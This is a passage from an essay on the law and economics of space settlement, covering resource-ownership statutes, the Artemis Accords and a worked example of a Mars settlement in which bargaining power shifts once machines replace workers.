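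A 2015 US law lets American citizens and companies own, use and sell resources they extract in space. It also states that the United States does not thereby claim sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Supporters compare mining in space to fishing on the high seas, where a crew can own its catch but not the ocean. Critics reply that a company that removes all the ice from a crater has in effect appropriated the crater. GAO notes that no binding international framework exists to settle such disputes.

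The 1967 treaty also protects the ownership of machines, including those that people build on another world. A company can own its robots and, under some national laws, the metal they dig up, but under current law no country can grant anyone title to the ground or offer settlers on Mars anything like the Homestead Act. In a 1995 paper, Zubrin expected land sales to bring money into the Martian economy, but those sales would require a change in the law or buyers who trusted a title that no state on Earth could grant.

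Free access to land could help poor or dissenting settlers, because a company that reached a valley first couldn't lawfully fence it off. In practice, though, robots could occupy the best places. In Metzger and colleagues' model, an industry started by machines on a lunar ridge with sunlight 70% of the time grows more than ten times as large as one started with sunlight 40% of the time. Few ridges get that much sunlight. The Artemis Accords, a non-binding agreement led by the United States and signed by more than 50 countries, provide for "safety zones" around each operation. Safety zones around the brightest ridges could work much like ownership.

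Settlers would also remain under some government's authority, though its police may be far away. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and lets them keep jurisdiction over the spacecraft they register and the people aboard.

### One settlement, with workers and without

Suppose a settlement on Mars earns \$1 billion a year making fuel and machine parts for mines in the asteroid belt. At first it needs 1,000 workers. Later, machines do all the work and 50 people live there, some of them former workers and their children. This example uses Zubrin's figure of \$300,000 as the price of a ticket in either direction, and the other numbers are invented.

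| | Firm on Earth owns the machines, 1,000 workers | Firm on Earth owns the machines, 50 residents | Residents own the machines, 1,000 workers | Residents own the machines, 50 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can strike | The workers, at great cost to the firm | Nobody, to any effect | Any group that the others depend on | Nobody, and they have no employer |
| Who can leave | Those the firm will sell a ticket | Almost anyone | Those who can pay, if the others agree to lose them | Anyone, with a share of the machines if the rules allow it |
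| Who can be expelled | Troublemakers, but not the whole workforce | Everyone | Individuals, though the others lose their work | Individuals, and the others gain their share |
| Who can found a rival settlement | Almost nobody | Nobody without other machines | A group of about 1,000 | Perhaps a family |

The 1,000 workers have a lot of leverage when a firm on Earth needs them. Replacements would take at least six months to arrive, and a six-month strike would cost the firm \$500 million. Raising everyone's pay by \$100,000 would cost \$100 million a year, so the firm would do better to agree. It controls the air, but cutting off the whole workforce would end production. It could still threaten individual leaders. It also has a reason to stop workers from going home, and because it owns the ships, it could hold the workers as effectively as Russian landlords held serfs.

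Once machines do the work, the firm has no reason to stop residents from leaving or to let them stay. If air, food and medical care cost \$200,000 a year for each of the 50 residents, the firm spends \$10 million a year on them. Tickets to Earth for all 50 would cost \$15 million, so expelling them would pay for itself in 18 months. They couldn't prevent this by refusing to work. Their best protection would be a court on Earth that could fine the firm, so they might want the authorities to be closer.

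If the residents own the settlement, they no longer answer to a distant employer, but they can still come into conflict with each other. As long as the settlement needs 1,000 people, the 20 technicians who run the air plant can demand concessions from everyone else by threatening to stop work. A minority of 50 who dislike how the majority governs can't leave and start their own settlement, because 50 people are too few to run one. But the majority also needs them, because each person produces \$1 million a year on average, and the others would lose that output if they drove people out.

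With machines, the same \$1 billion gives each of the 50 residents \$20 million a year. Like a farming family on its own land, they wouldn't have to please an employer, and they wouldn't have to farm either. But the majority would also lose its economic reason to keep people. If 49 residents expel the fiftieth and split that person's share, each gains about \$400,000 a year. Gulf states have the same incentive to exclude people when they share oil money among their citizens.

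But the minority could now leave. If ten residents took a fifth of the machines, they could live as well in the next valley as they had before. O'Neill thought a self-sufficient habitat needed about 10,000 people, but with machines that could do every job, a few friends might be enough. They might not even need a full share, because if the machines could double their number every year, someone who left with 1% of them would, in about seven years, have as many as the whole settlement had at the start. People who could leave so easily would be hard to oppress, and groups with unusual beliefs could live by them without first persuading thousands of others to join.

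For this to work, the rules have to let people take machines with them when they leave. If the settlement owns everything jointly and the majority refuses to divide it, dissenters are as stuck as the firm's tenants. The rules would also have to be hard to override. A would-be dictator needs many people to cooperate in a settlement of 1,000 workers, but may need only control of the robots in one where they do the work for 50 residents. Separate air plants and controls for each household's machines would make a takeover harder.

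Even a settlement that owned its machines might depend on outsiders. In Metzger and colleagues' proposal, the fifth generation of machines still gets 1% of its electronics from Earth, and whoever supplies that 1% could demand a high price for it. A manufacturer could also keep the ability to switch the machines off remotely. And 50 people with \$1 billion a year would be a target for robbery. Reason's reviewer noticed that O'Neill hadn't addressed how a habitat would defend itself, and a small settlement would have to rely on its robots, its allies or being little known.

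Most people couldn't start as owners, because they would need to buy machines as well as a ticket. Many immigrants came to nineteenth-century America with little money, worked for wages and saved. Poor settlers couldn't do the same on a frontier where machines did all the work, unless someone gave them a share of the machines before they left or when they arrived.
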